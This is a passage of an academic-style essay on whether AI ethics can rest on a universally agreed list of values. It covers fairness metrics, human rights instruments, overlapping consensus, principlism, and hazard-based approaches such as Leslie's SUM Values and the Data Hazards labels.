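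Corrêa and colleagues give a similar example for fairness. The Internet Society connects it with AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all, while New Zealand's AI Forum defines it as AI that does not unjustly harm people. A system that benefited only the rich and harmed nobody would fit the Forum's definition but hardly the Internet Society's account. Most writers on accountability hold developers responsible for their systems, but some also hold users and even algorithms responsible. Ienca and Vayena concluded from their 116 documents that the guidelines "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice".

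Documents cannot show how people in different places understand ethical terms when they apply them. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica, New Zealand and France, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked each expert to define the same five terms (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) based on the expert's own cultural context.

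Several experts said that privacy belongs to families and communities as well as to individuals. One explained that Māori people speak of "us" rather than "I", and objected that privacy laws recognise only the individual. On this view, a woman who agrees to share her genetic data may be giving away something that is not hers alone, and her signature alone on a consent form does not solve the problem. Experts connected transparency with trust more than with technical disclosure. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain and, when nobody could tell them, became reluctant to share their data. Many experts thought fairness began with access. They considered a service unfair if people without electricity or an internet connection could not use it, even if it treated all its users equally.

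Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these views are in any country. The researchers chose people partly for convenience, and they asked for definitions based on culture, which invited answers that stress cultural difference. If asked a different question, a French or American respondent might also have said that privacy concerns families. The interviews do show that people who know the standard vocabulary well can use it to ask for different things. The experts did not reject the five words and mostly wanted to add to them, for example with community and collective wellbeing.

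### One word, two incompatible demands

People who use the same word sometimes want incompatible things, and in the case of fairness this can be proved with arithmetic. Suppose a council uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to flag benefit claims for a fraud investigation. It checks 100 claims from each of two groups of residents. In group A, 50 of the claims are fraudulent, and in group B, 20 are, so the groups' base rates (the proportions of claims that are fraudulent) are 50% and 20%. These rates are far higher than any real council would see, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

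The classifier appears to treat the groups alike. In each, it catches 80% of the fraudulent claims, and 80% of the claims it flags are in fact fraudulent. The full results are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 20 |
| Honest claims | 50 | 80 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Honest claims flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
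| Share of honest claims flagged (false positive rate) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Under this classifier, an honest claimant in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B. Someone who thinks fairness means that a flag should be equally reliable for everyone will approve of the classifier, while someone who thinks it means that innocent people should face the same risk in every group will call it discriminatory.

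The council cannot fix this by buying a slightly better program, because the other figures determine the false positive rate:

false positive rate = share of fraud caught × (1 − reliability of a flag) ÷ reliability of a flag × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

The false positive rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 20%, for group A and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5%, for group B. As long as the base rates differ and the classifier produces some false positives, at least one of the three measures must differ between the groups. If the council insisted on a false positive rate of 20% in both groups and still caught 80% of the fraud, the classifier would flag 16 honest claims in group B alongside the 16 fraudulent ones. Half of the flags in group B would be wrong, compared with a fifth in group A.

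A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Corrêa and colleagues recall that journalists reported in 2016 that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk without going on to reoffend. The company behind the program replied that a given score meant much the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both sides appealed to fairness and both could be right about the numbers, so a guideline that only requires AI to be fair would not have helped the courts.

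### The same ranking

Even people who mean the same thing by their words may disagree about which value comes first. The surveys of guidelines give little evidence about this, because counting how many documents mention privacy does not measure how much the writers would give up for it. Corrêa and colleagues found that governments most often mention transparency, companies reliability, and civil society organisations fairness. That may reflect different priorities, but an organisation can mention a value often and still readily sacrifice it.

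The study by Curry and colleagues had a similar limitation. Its coders recorded only whether a rule was present, so it could not measure how strongly people held the rule or what they did when two rules conflicted. From their reading, the researchers had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others did the reverse. In some, the duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming, while others put group solidarity above it. Their theory predicts such variation, since people who face different problems of cooperation should value different solutions. But this is still only an impression, and the study's well-known figure of 99.9% agreement is not evidence for or against it.

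The largest direct comparison of priorities comes from an online game. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (*Nature*, 2018), Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill if it could not spare both. The groups differed in number, age, sex, social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, among other things. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, players strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

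These preferences varied in strength between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which contains most of Latin America, favoured the young more strongly and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

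These differences in priority are real but mostly a matter of degree, since average players in different clusters seldom had opposite moral preferences. The players were also volunteers with internet access, many of them young, educated men, and few had ever faced such a decision. National averages also hide disagreement within each country. The players' preference for saving the young conflicts with some expert guidance. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, whose report is among Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents, had ruled out choosing between victims by age. This conflict shows that experts and the public can rank the same considerations differently, but a global majority for saving the young would not show that the commission was wrong.

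### Adoption by states

If universal acceptance means formal agreement by governments, the list of values in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* comes close. All 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. It lists four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It also sets out ten principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. By comparison, Oguine and colleagues count 47 countries supporting the OECD's recommendation on AI.

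Member states apply UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics voluntarily, since it is not a treaty, although they agreed to bring it to the attention of their authorities and report on what they did about it. Its provisions include advice against using AI for social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) or mass surveillance, but several of the governments that adopted it run large surveillance programmes. The states also did not agree on how to rank its values and principles. They recognised that these may conflict in practice and left conflicts to be settled by assessing each situation, within the limits of human rights.

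The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member of UNESCO in 2021 and had no part in adopting the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. The Recommendation does not lapse when a member leaves, so in late 2026 it is still the most widely adopted statement of AI ethics, though it is voluntary.

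The strategies governments write for themselves are perhaps a better guide to what they accept. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found them in 95. They analysed the 74 available in English. Of these, 68 supported the ethical use of AI and 71 supported national AI research, but only 23 included human rights as a goal. Respect for human dignity appeared in fewer than 35, as did diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation.

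The values that UNESCO's members adopted include human rights, dignity, diversity and inclusion. Nearly half of the strategies are older than the Recommendation, so the figures don't show that governments approved the list and then ignored it. Faveri and Bhasin also counted updated strategies separately, so some countries appear more than once. And a state may protect human rights through its constitution and see no need to repeat them in a plan for economic growth. The figures do show that almost every government feels obliged to endorse "ethical AI", but that the values it includes remain optional. Agreement also varied by region. African countries' strategies followed the African Union's fairly closely, while many EU members gave diversity and inclusion less attention than the European Commission did.

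### What agreement on words is worth

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt thinks agreement on AI principles has rather little value. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he observes that the people who draft these principles have to satisfy companies, governments and professions with very different interests, and can do so only by using abstract words. Philosophers call concepts like "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested, because people with different political and philosophical views can reasonably keep disagreeing about what they require, even after careful thought. A company and its critics can therefore both sign a statement in favour of fairness and discover what they disagree about only when someone has to build a system.

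Mittelstadt adds that a consensus on principles does not justify the more specific rules people derive from them. Even if everyone agrees that the council's fraud classifier should be fair, somebody must still decide that fairness means equal false positive rates, and then what rate is low enough. Agreement on fairness supports neither decision, so each needs its own justification. There is also no universally accepted ranking of principles to settle conflicts between them. A company can endorse the principles without giving anything up and improve its reputation, and politicians gain an excuse not to regulate it. Mittelstadt calls the result a compromise that people mistake for a consensus.

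One could reply that vague agreement is still useful, and Mittelstadt partly agrees. Shared principles can focus public debate on common problems, and loose wording lets people adapt a principle to circumstances its drafters did not foresee. Shared principles may also change who has to explain themselves. A council that has publicly committed to fairness can expect honest claimants in group A to ask why they face four times the risk of an investigation. The council may have a good answer, but it can't easily dismiss the question as irrelevant. Without the commitment, it could just point to the money it had recovered.

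Medicine offers some support for this reply. The bioethical principles that AI ethics borrowed are no more precise in medicine than on AI lists, but Mittelstadt credits them with giving doctors a common language for identifying bad practice. Mittelstadt argues that they succeed because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, can draw on their profession's centuries of experience, have ethics committees that turn the principles into rules for particular cases, and can lose their licence for breaking those rules. AI developers have little of this. Mittelstadt cites a study in which a large computing association's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research on professional codes, also cited by Mittelstadt, found that they changed behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

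If that is the explanation, the vagueness of AI principles matters less than the lack of anyone with both the job of making them specific and the power to enforce the result. This varies a good deal between organisations. Mittelstadt mainly criticises private companies, and he allows that public bodies may have a commitment to the public interest built into their institutions. A British council answers to auditors, courts and voters, and has legal duties on equality and data protection. A list of vague words could therefore do more good there than in a company whose managers answer mainly to shareholders.

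This also affects how much Leslie and colleagues can conclude from the lack of a universally accepted list. They are right that no such list exists if acceptance includes agreement on meaning and ranking. But they describe their own four values as a launching point for conversation, which does not require that much agreement. The planning team in the invented borough could start with "fairness" and benefit from quickly finding out that its members mean different things by it.

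## Agreeing on a list without agreeing on the reasons

Two officials can both want privacy on a council's list of values for different reasons. One may believe that surveillance leads to harm, and the other that people are entitled to decide what others know about them. They could write the list without settling who is right. The main reply to the claim that no list can be the starting point for AI ethics is that people who will never share a moral theory may still agree on a list. Lawyers, political philosophers and bioethicists have each developed a version of this reply, and they differ over what people need to agree on.

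### The Universal Declaration

A human right is an entitlement, mainly against governments, that a person has simply by being human. Here, people agree on human rights if they accept the same entitlements, even if some trace them to God and others to human nature or the lessons of history.

The best-known list is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An eighteen-member United Nations commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt drafted it, and the General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948. Of the 58 member states, 48 voted in favour and none against. Saudi Arabia, South Africa, the Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained, and two states did not vote.

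The Declaration's drafters deliberately left out why people have rights. Brazil's delegate wanted the first article to mention that human beings are created in the image of God, and an earlier draft said they were endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. The Chinese delegate argued for leaving such questions aside, and the final text says only that people are "endowed with reason and conscience". The drafters found it easier to agree on what governments must not do. According to First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights*, nearly all of the Declaration's thirty principles rested on bitter memories of recent abuses.

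The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain is the usual source for the idea that such an agreement does not require shared reasons. In his introduction to a collection of essays that UNESCO published in 1949, he described a meeting at which someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they did agree, as long as nobody asked them why. Maritain was convinced that only his own justification, based on natural law (the doctrine that human nature determines how people ought to live), was true. But he thought that people from different traditions could agree on what to do even though they would never agree on a justification.

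The essays came from a survey that UNESCO ran in 1947. The anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) that UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies, yet some later writers treated the survey as proof that the principles behind the Declaration are found in every culture. A committee of experts turned the replies into a report for the drafting commission, most of whose members apparently did not know the survey existed. The commission voted 8 to 4 not to distribute the report or use it in the drafting. Maritain's part in the drafting was also small, and Pallares Yabur (2018) describes his formal contributions as brief in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*.

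The replies did not all agree, either. The British art historian Herbert Read wrote that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* prints 22 replies that the 1949 collection omitted, along with several refusals to take part. Goodale considers it implausible that the survey showed human rights to be universal. So Maritain's story is about people in UNESCO's circle. The missing references to God and nature are better evidence than his story that governments can agree on rights without agreeing on their source.

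### The anthropologists' objection

The 1949 collection left out a contribution from the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits. A revised version appeared as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), addressed to the UN commission. Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings and not just express the values of Western Europe and America. He argued that people absorb their society's values so early and so thoroughly that those values seem self-evident. He also argued that no scientific method exists for ranking cultures and that standards are relative to the culture they come from. A declaration based on one culture's moral code would therefore not apply to humanity as a whole. His worry was also political, because European and American governments had long used supposedly absolute values to justify ruling other peoples.

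The relativist part of this argument is weak. If all standards are relative to a culture, so is the demand to respect other cultures, which Herskovits wanted everyone to accept. He also proposed a worldwide standard, that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom. That standard offers little to someone whose society defines freedom in a way that excludes them. Herskovits thought a people's deeper cultural values could restrain an oppressive government. That may sometimes be true, but those values won't help someone whom the culture itself mistreats.

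His complaint about who was left out is harder to dismiss. Only four African states belonged to the UN in 1948, including South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid. European empires governed most of the rest of the continent and much of Asia. Later endorsement has partly made up for this. At a 1993 conference in Vienna, 171 states, including most of the former colonies, reaffirmed their commitment to the Declaration's purposes. But a state that joins after a text is drafted can accept or reject it more easily than change it.

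The anthropologists eventually changed their minds, and in 1999 the association's members voted for a declaration supporting human rights. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) describes the 1947 text as Herskovits's personal work, though it came to be seen as the association's position. The new statement treats rights as inherent in human existence, but calls earlier attempts to write them down "culture-bound". It also reports that cultures differ over what a person is and how individual rights relate to collective ones. An anthropologist can now accept the list of rights and still dispute what its items mean.

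It is hard to say whether the states that adopted the Declaration agreed on principle or only made a truce. The Declaration was not binding, so a government gave up little by voting for it. In 1966, UN members turned it into two binding treaties, one on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights. Both the United States and China still endorse the Declaration, but the United States has ratified only the first treaty and China only the second.

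### Human rights as a basis for AI governance

In the borough that wants a machine-learning model to find building sites, both sides could quote the Declaration. Homeless families could cite Article 25, which includes housing in the right to an adequate standard of living. The neighbours could cite Article 21, the right to take part in the government of one's country, though it does not specifically include a say over planning applications. The Declaration does not rank these rights. Article 29 allows the law to limit them for the sake of other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare, but the two sides could still disagree about which limits are justified.

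Unlike most AI ethics lists, however, human rights have courts to interpret and enforce them. Over decades, judges have established that some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, and that a government may restrict many others only for a legitimate purpose and no more than necessary. Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna relied on this advantage in 2020 when they argued that human rights are the most promising ethical standards for AI. Companies can interpret "fairness" as they please, but they can't so easily reinterpret a right that has case law and a regulator or court to enforce it. This largely answers Mittelstadt's complaint that nobody has both the job of making AI principles specific and the power to enforce the result. The answer doesn't hold everywhere, because many countries have no court that can enforce human rights against the government,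 let alone against a foreign technology company.

UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics also appeals to human rights but is voluntary. The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, has written a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty intended to make the use of AI fully consistent with all three. Its short list of principles includes human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, equality, privacy, and reliability.

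The treaty does not bind anyone yet. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the treaty takes effect just over three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

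The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU. Uruguay is the only one from Latin America. No African state has signed, and neither have China or India. The Council's members, the EU and 11 other states negotiated the text. Any other country may join, but it has to accept what they agreed. Herskovits raised a similar problem with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which he feared would reflect only the values of Western Europe and America.

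Even the signatories have not accepted identical duties. Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them (Council of the European Union, 2024). For other companies, a party need only "address risks and impacts" consistently with the treaty's purpose, and declare how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The resulting protections could be similar or very different. If the UK ratified, the convention would clearly cover a council such as the one in the housing case, but it might not cover a resident's complaint about a private landlord's tenant-screening software.

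### Overlapping consensus

Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus requires more than people happening to sign the same list. People with different reasonable comprehensive doctrines must all endorse the same political conception of justice, each for moral reasons that their own doctrine supplies. A comprehensive doctrine is a religious, philosophical or moral outlook that covers much of human life, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because forced faith has no value, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery.

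Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps because it would lose too much by breaking it. His example was the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Either side would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become strong enough. An overlapping consensus would survive such a change in power, because each side has its own moral reason to keep the agreement. This gives a fairly clear test, but it is hard to apply before power shifts. A technology company's support for privacy rules while regulators are strong, for example, doesn't show whether the company would still support them if regulators became weaker.

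Rawls also had a general principle for resolving conflicts. His conception of justice gives basic liberties priority over economic gains, so a government may not restrict freedom of speech to make people richer. But this priority is part of a political conception for a constitutional democracy. It would not settle a council's choice between a fall detector that protects tenants' privacy and one that detects more falls.

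The consensus also doesn't include everybody. Rawls asked only that reasonable doctrines support it, and he called people reasonable if they would propose fair terms of cooperation and accept the burdens of judgment. This excludes, by definition, someone who wants the state to enforce one religion. Such an exclusion is easier to defend in a democracy, where people who reject the terms can still vote, than in a set of rules for the whole world.

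Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, took up the idea for AI in a 2020 article on the alignment of AI systems with human values. He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can each endorse on reflection, rather than look for the one true moral theory and build it into their systems. He considered a global overlapping consensus on human rights as one possibility, since philosophers have defended such rights from African, Islamic, Confucian and Western starting points. An AI system that respected those rights would at least not help a government torture people, whichever tradition its user came from.

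However, a philosopher's defence of human rights from within Confucianism shows that a Confucian can endorse them, not that most do. The evidence on governments is mixed. Nearly all have adopted UNESCO's recommendation, but few national AI strategies name human rights as a goal. Rawls himself expected less agreement between societies than within a democracy. His list of human rights for relations between peoples was much shorter than the Declaration's. It included freedom from slavery and enough liberty of conscience for people to practise their religion, but no right to democratic government. A global consensus may therefore exist but be too limited for much of what people ask of AI. It would rule out persecution, but it would offer little guidance on how frankly a chatbot should talk to a grieving user.

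### Incompletely theorized agreements

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that people often find it easier to agree on a particular decision than on a principle. In 1995 he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept an outcome, and perhaps a narrow rule that accounts for it, without agreeing on the general theory behind it. Judges often do this. Three judges can find that an employer dismissed someone unlawfully even if one cares about economic efficiency, another about dignity and the third only about precedent.

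Sunstein contrasted this with agreement on an abstract principle that people apply differently. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether abortion is murder. Most AI value lists resemble this second case, because their supporters agree on the word "fairness" but disagree about which classifier is fair. Sunstein's proposal therefore offers little support to people who want to defend a list. In the borough, a homelessness charity and a conservation group might both support turning an empty council office into flats, the charity because it houses people and the conservationists because it spares a field. They could agree on the conversion without a list of values.

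Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They were concerned about a division between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more capable future systems. They recommended setting aside a theoretical disagreement if it seems intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support rules against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect public debate now and the second because a misinformed society will cope badly with more dangerous systems later. They also suggested that the groups cooperate on military AI and on whether researchers should publish work that others could misuse.

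Stix and Maas argue partly from strategy, assuming that researchers have more influence on policymakers when they act together. They point to the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, agreed on concrete goals, and helped to prepare the treaty of 1972. As an example of disunity, they cite a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003. A few chosen cases cannot establish that unity made the difference, and the missile treaty also suited both superpowers. Both of the groups that Stix and Maas want to bring together consist of experts, so unless others join them, the people whom the policy affects will not be party to the agreement.

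Stix and Maas acknowledge that people who have not discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down when AI changes. An early agreement may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst result is an agreement on something like "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without leading to any action. They would rather see agreement on a certification scheme with named safety tests. Such an agreement settles the case it was made for, but if privacy and safety conflict in a later policy, the parties have to start again.

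The agreement can still be principled, because the charity and the conservation group each have a sincere moral reason to want the office converted, and neither is giving in to the other's power. But their reasons support agreement only on that building, and they may disagree about the next site, which may well be a field.

### Common morality and its critics

The commission that shaped modern research ethics in the United States seems to have worked in the way Sunstein describes. Congress set it up in 1974, after the Tuskegee scandal, to recommend rules for experiments on human beings. Albert Jonsen, one of its eleven members, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for it, later recalled that the commissioners usually agreed about particular kinds of experiment but disagreed when they explained why. The commission still published a short list of general principles.

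Tom Beauchamp, who drafted much of that list, and James Childress developed a similar one in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Their four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence and justice. Beauchamp leaned towards utilitarianism and Childress did not, but both could accept all four. In later editions they based the principles on a "common morality", which they defined as the norms that all people committed to morality share, such as not killing, telling the truth and keeping promises. They distinguished it from the particular moralities of religions, professions and cultures, which add further norms and differ from one another.

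The definition makes the claim harder to refute, because a defender could reply that anyone who rejects one of the norms is not committed to morality. Beauchamp answered that researchers could first select people by some other sign of moral commitment and then ask them about the norms. Curry and colleagues found some support for shared norms in a survey of sixty societies, but they did not test these four principles. Autonomy is the least likely of them to be universal, at least if it means that an individual patient should decide without the family.

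K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued in a 1990 article that the four principles are not really principles. The article also popularised the mocking name "principlism". A genuine principle, such as the utilitarian instruction to produce the most happiness, sums up a theory and directs people's actions. "Justice" on a list reminds a doctor to think about who gets what, but it covers several competing theories of justice and gives no instruction about which to use. Clouser and Gert did not object to the idea of a common morality, which Gert also believed in.

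According to Clouser and Gert, the trouble becomes obvious when principles conflict. Suppose an adult who understands the risks refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds and will probably die without it. Autonomy favours respecting the refusal, but beneficence favours giving the transfusion. Because no theory connects the two, the list cannot determine which should prevail. The doctor has to decide on some other basis, but may believe that the decision came from the principles.

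Beauchamp and Childress replied that people can make principles more specific and then weigh any remaining conflicts. A hospital might specify that doctors must respect a competent adult's informed refusal. That rule settles the transfusion case, and English law has adopted much the same one. This is a good answer to the charge that lists are useless. But the four principles do not imply the rule, and a hospital could have adopted the opposite one without contradicting them. As Mittelstadt says of fairness in AI, the more specific rule needs its own justification.

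Gert's alternative was a theory with ten moral rules and a procedure for exceptions. Someone who wants to break a rule must describe the case in morally relevant terms and then ask whether they would want everyone to know that such violations are allowed. Gert conceded that informed and impartial people could still answer differently, so his theory narrows disagreement but doesn't always end it. Many philosophers also reject the theory. A stronger theory could settle more conflicts, but fewer people would accept it. A community with deep moral disagreements can't avoid this trade-off by adding a theory to its list, because its members disagree about which theory to add.

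### How much of the no-list claim survives

Governments with opposed ideologies adopted the Declaration, so the moral and cultural variety that Leslie and colleagues cite does not rule out a shared list just because people's ultimate reasons differ. A British planning team already has a list to start from, because the Human Rights Act binds it.

However, the reasons people set aside tend to matter again when they face a new case. The two officials who both want privacy on the list may agree for years, because most surveillance that takes away people's control also exposes them to harm. Then a company offers the council a model that infers residents' incomes from their shopping to help plan affordable housing, with safeguards that make harm very unlikely. The official who fears harm can approve it, but the one who cares about control will object that nobody asked the residents. Alasdair MacIntyre,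 who thought natural rights were fictions, also criticised the UN for declaring them without giving good reasons. The lack of an agreed justification doesn't show that rights are fictions, but it does matter here, because the officials need to know what privacy is for in order to apply it. AI produces many such cases, so a list without reasons is probably less dependable in AI ethics than in a field that changes slowly.

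The strict version of the no-list claim therefore holds, because people who set their reasons aside still lack shared meanings and a way to settle conflicts. But a list can serve as a starting point, so the broader version is wrong. Agreement is also much firmer on some items than on others. People with very different reasons have kept agreeing that slavery and torture are wrong, and these are specific things that some people did to others, whereas dignity and fairness are abstract ideals. This gives some support to Leslie and colleagues' proposal to begin with what can go wrong.

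## Starting from hazards instead of values

Leslie and colleagues propose that AI ethics start from hazards and work back to values. Whether it can do so depends partly on what counts as a hazard, and writers on AI use the word in several ways.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a feature of a system or its use that could cause harm. A harm is a setback to someone's interests or rights, or to a shared good. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

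In the fall detector that sends full video from older tenants' flats to a control room, the hazard is the video feed. A harm occurs if an employee copies footage of a tenant undressing and shows it to friends. The risk depends on how many employees can see and copy the footage, and on how badly the tenant would suffer if it got out. The council could lower the risk by vetting its staff and disabling copying, but the hazard would remain because the cameras would still be filming. Buying the other design, which records only outlines, would remove most of the hazard.

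A hazard alone is therefore not a reason to reject a system. A piece on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2023) compares data tools with bleach, which people use sensibly at home even though it is dangerous. A council also can't judge how worried to be from a list of hazards, because that depends on how likely and how severe the harm is in a particular setting.

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI hazard differently, as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to harm, which includes near misses. By their definition, it would also be a hazard if a manager caught the employee copying the footage before anyone else saw it. Leslie and colleagues use the word even more loosely, calling the same four items hazards, harms and risks. Most of the four are harms in the sense used here.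 "Loss of autonomy", for instance, is a setback to a person, while the corresponding hazard might be a program that makes decisions for them. The distinction matters because anyone who describes the problem as a loss of autonomy has already decided that autonomy is worth having.

### From four hazards to four values

*AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) derives values from hazards in two steps. It names the ethical concern behind each hazard, then turns that concern into a value phrased as an instruction. It illustrates the values with an imagined AI system that analyses how a psychiatric patient speaks and suggests follow-up questions to the psychiatrist.

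| Hazard | Concern | Value | In the psychiatrist's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | Agency | Respect the dignity of individual persons | The patient is uncomfortable with a machine analysing their speech |
| Loss of interpersonal connection and empathy | Interaction | Connect with each other sincerely, openly and inclusively | The system makes the conversation between patient and psychiatrist worse |
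| Poor-quality or hazardous outcomes | Wellbeing | Care for the wellbeing of each and all | Poor data lead to errors that harm the patient |
| Bias, injustice, inequality and discrimination | Justice | Protect the priorities of social values, justice and the public interest | Data from one part of the population lead the system to treat other groups unjustly |

Loss of autonomy covers automated social services that leave people with less say over their own lives, violations of their sense of privacy, and algorithmic nudging, in which a program steers people by predicting how they will react. These threaten people's agency, their capacity to choose how to live. Under the resulting value, Respect, a team should protect people's ability to make free and informed decisions, their right to be heard, and their private life.

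Leslie and colleagues count echo chambers on social media as a loss of connection, along with the feeling among people subject to automated decisions that they have been "reduced to statistics". They link this hazard to a concern for the integrity of social interaction and to the value Connect. But Connect also includes instructions for running a project, which are to include diverse people in the team's own work and to weigh all opinions sincerely. A council could restore human contact by giving every benefit claimant a caseworker without consulting anyone about the plan.

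Poor data, bad design or misuse can make a model harmful. Leslie and colleagues' most dramatic example is someone misusing a powerful AI model to make bioweapons. The concern here is wellbeing, including that of the biosphere, and the value is Care. But none of the four hazards includes damage to the environment, so the concern for the biosphere, which appears at the second step, isn't based on any of them.

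Bias is a hazard because models make accurate predictions by repeating the patterns in past data, including unjust ones. The concern it raises is justice, and the corresponding value is Protect, which covers equal treatment and the public interest. Protect also includes considering people around the globe and future generations, but the description of bias mentions neither group.

So the values contain much that the hazards do not support. Bioethics is another obvious source, since Respect, Care and Protect cover its main principles and only Connect is new. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge this borrowing, and they also attach a set of human rights to each value. They probably used the hazards to select and explain values they already held, rather than finding the values by studying hazards.

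### Six harms become four

A comparison with the 2019 guide strengthens this suspicion. Leslie began there with six potential harms, which the later workbook rearranges:

| Harm in 2019 | Treatment in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Remains a hazard of its own |
| Denial of individual autonomy, recourse and rights | Becomes loss of autonomy, without the point about recourse |
| Non-transparent, unexplainable or unjustifiable outcomes | Disappears from the list |
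| Invasions of privacy | Becomes part of loss of autonomy |
| Isolation and disintegration of social connection | Becomes loss of interpersonal connection and empathy |
| Unreliable, unsafe or poor-quality outcomes | Becomes poor-quality or hazardous outcomes, with more on misuse |

The meaning of the heading about autonomy changed between 2019 and 2023. In 2019, Leslie was worried about an accountability gap, where so many people help to design, build and run an AI system that someone it injures may be unable to hold anyone responsible. In 2023, the main worry was systems that steer people or take decisions away from them.

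The 2023 series still covers explainability and accountability, each in its own workbook. But suppose a resident of the borough cannot find out why the model marked a local garden as suitable for housing. The 2019 list includes that problem, while a team working from the 2023 list would have to think of it on its own.

Meanwhile, the four SUM Values kept their names. The main change to Respect is that it now includes the ability to lead a private life, in words Leslie used in 2019 to describe the harm of losing privacy. The new hazards match the values one to one, which the old harms did not. This may only be to make teaching easier, since a trainer can more easily explain a table with four matching rows. Still, if the hazards determined the values, one would expect the values to change when the hazards did.

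### Warning labels for data projects

The Data Hazards project also starts with what can go wrong, but it never converts hazards into values. Natalie Zelenka and Nina Di Cara founded it in 2021, when both were at the University of Bristol. They explain on the project's *About* page that they kept seeing the same problems in harmful technologies, and worried that many projects with a large effect on society escape ethics committees because they technically have no research participants.

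The Data Hazards labels are modelled on the warning symbols for chemicals. According to The Turing Way, an online handbook for data researchers, the first six came from papers on data ethics, and suggestions from workshops, conferences and the web brought the total to eleven. Di Cara and Zelenka estimate in *Using Data Hazards labels to promote better research culture* that about 100 people contributed. The labels include "Automates Decision Making", "Difficult To Understand" and "Ranks Or Classifies People".

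Each label has a picture, a description, examples and safety precautions that people should take before anyone uses the research. For "High Environmental Cost", the precautions include finding out whether a cloud provider uses renewable energy and rewriting code so that it uses less energy. These precautions are the method's main advantage over a list of values, because a programmer who reads "sustainability" on such a list still has to work out what to do.

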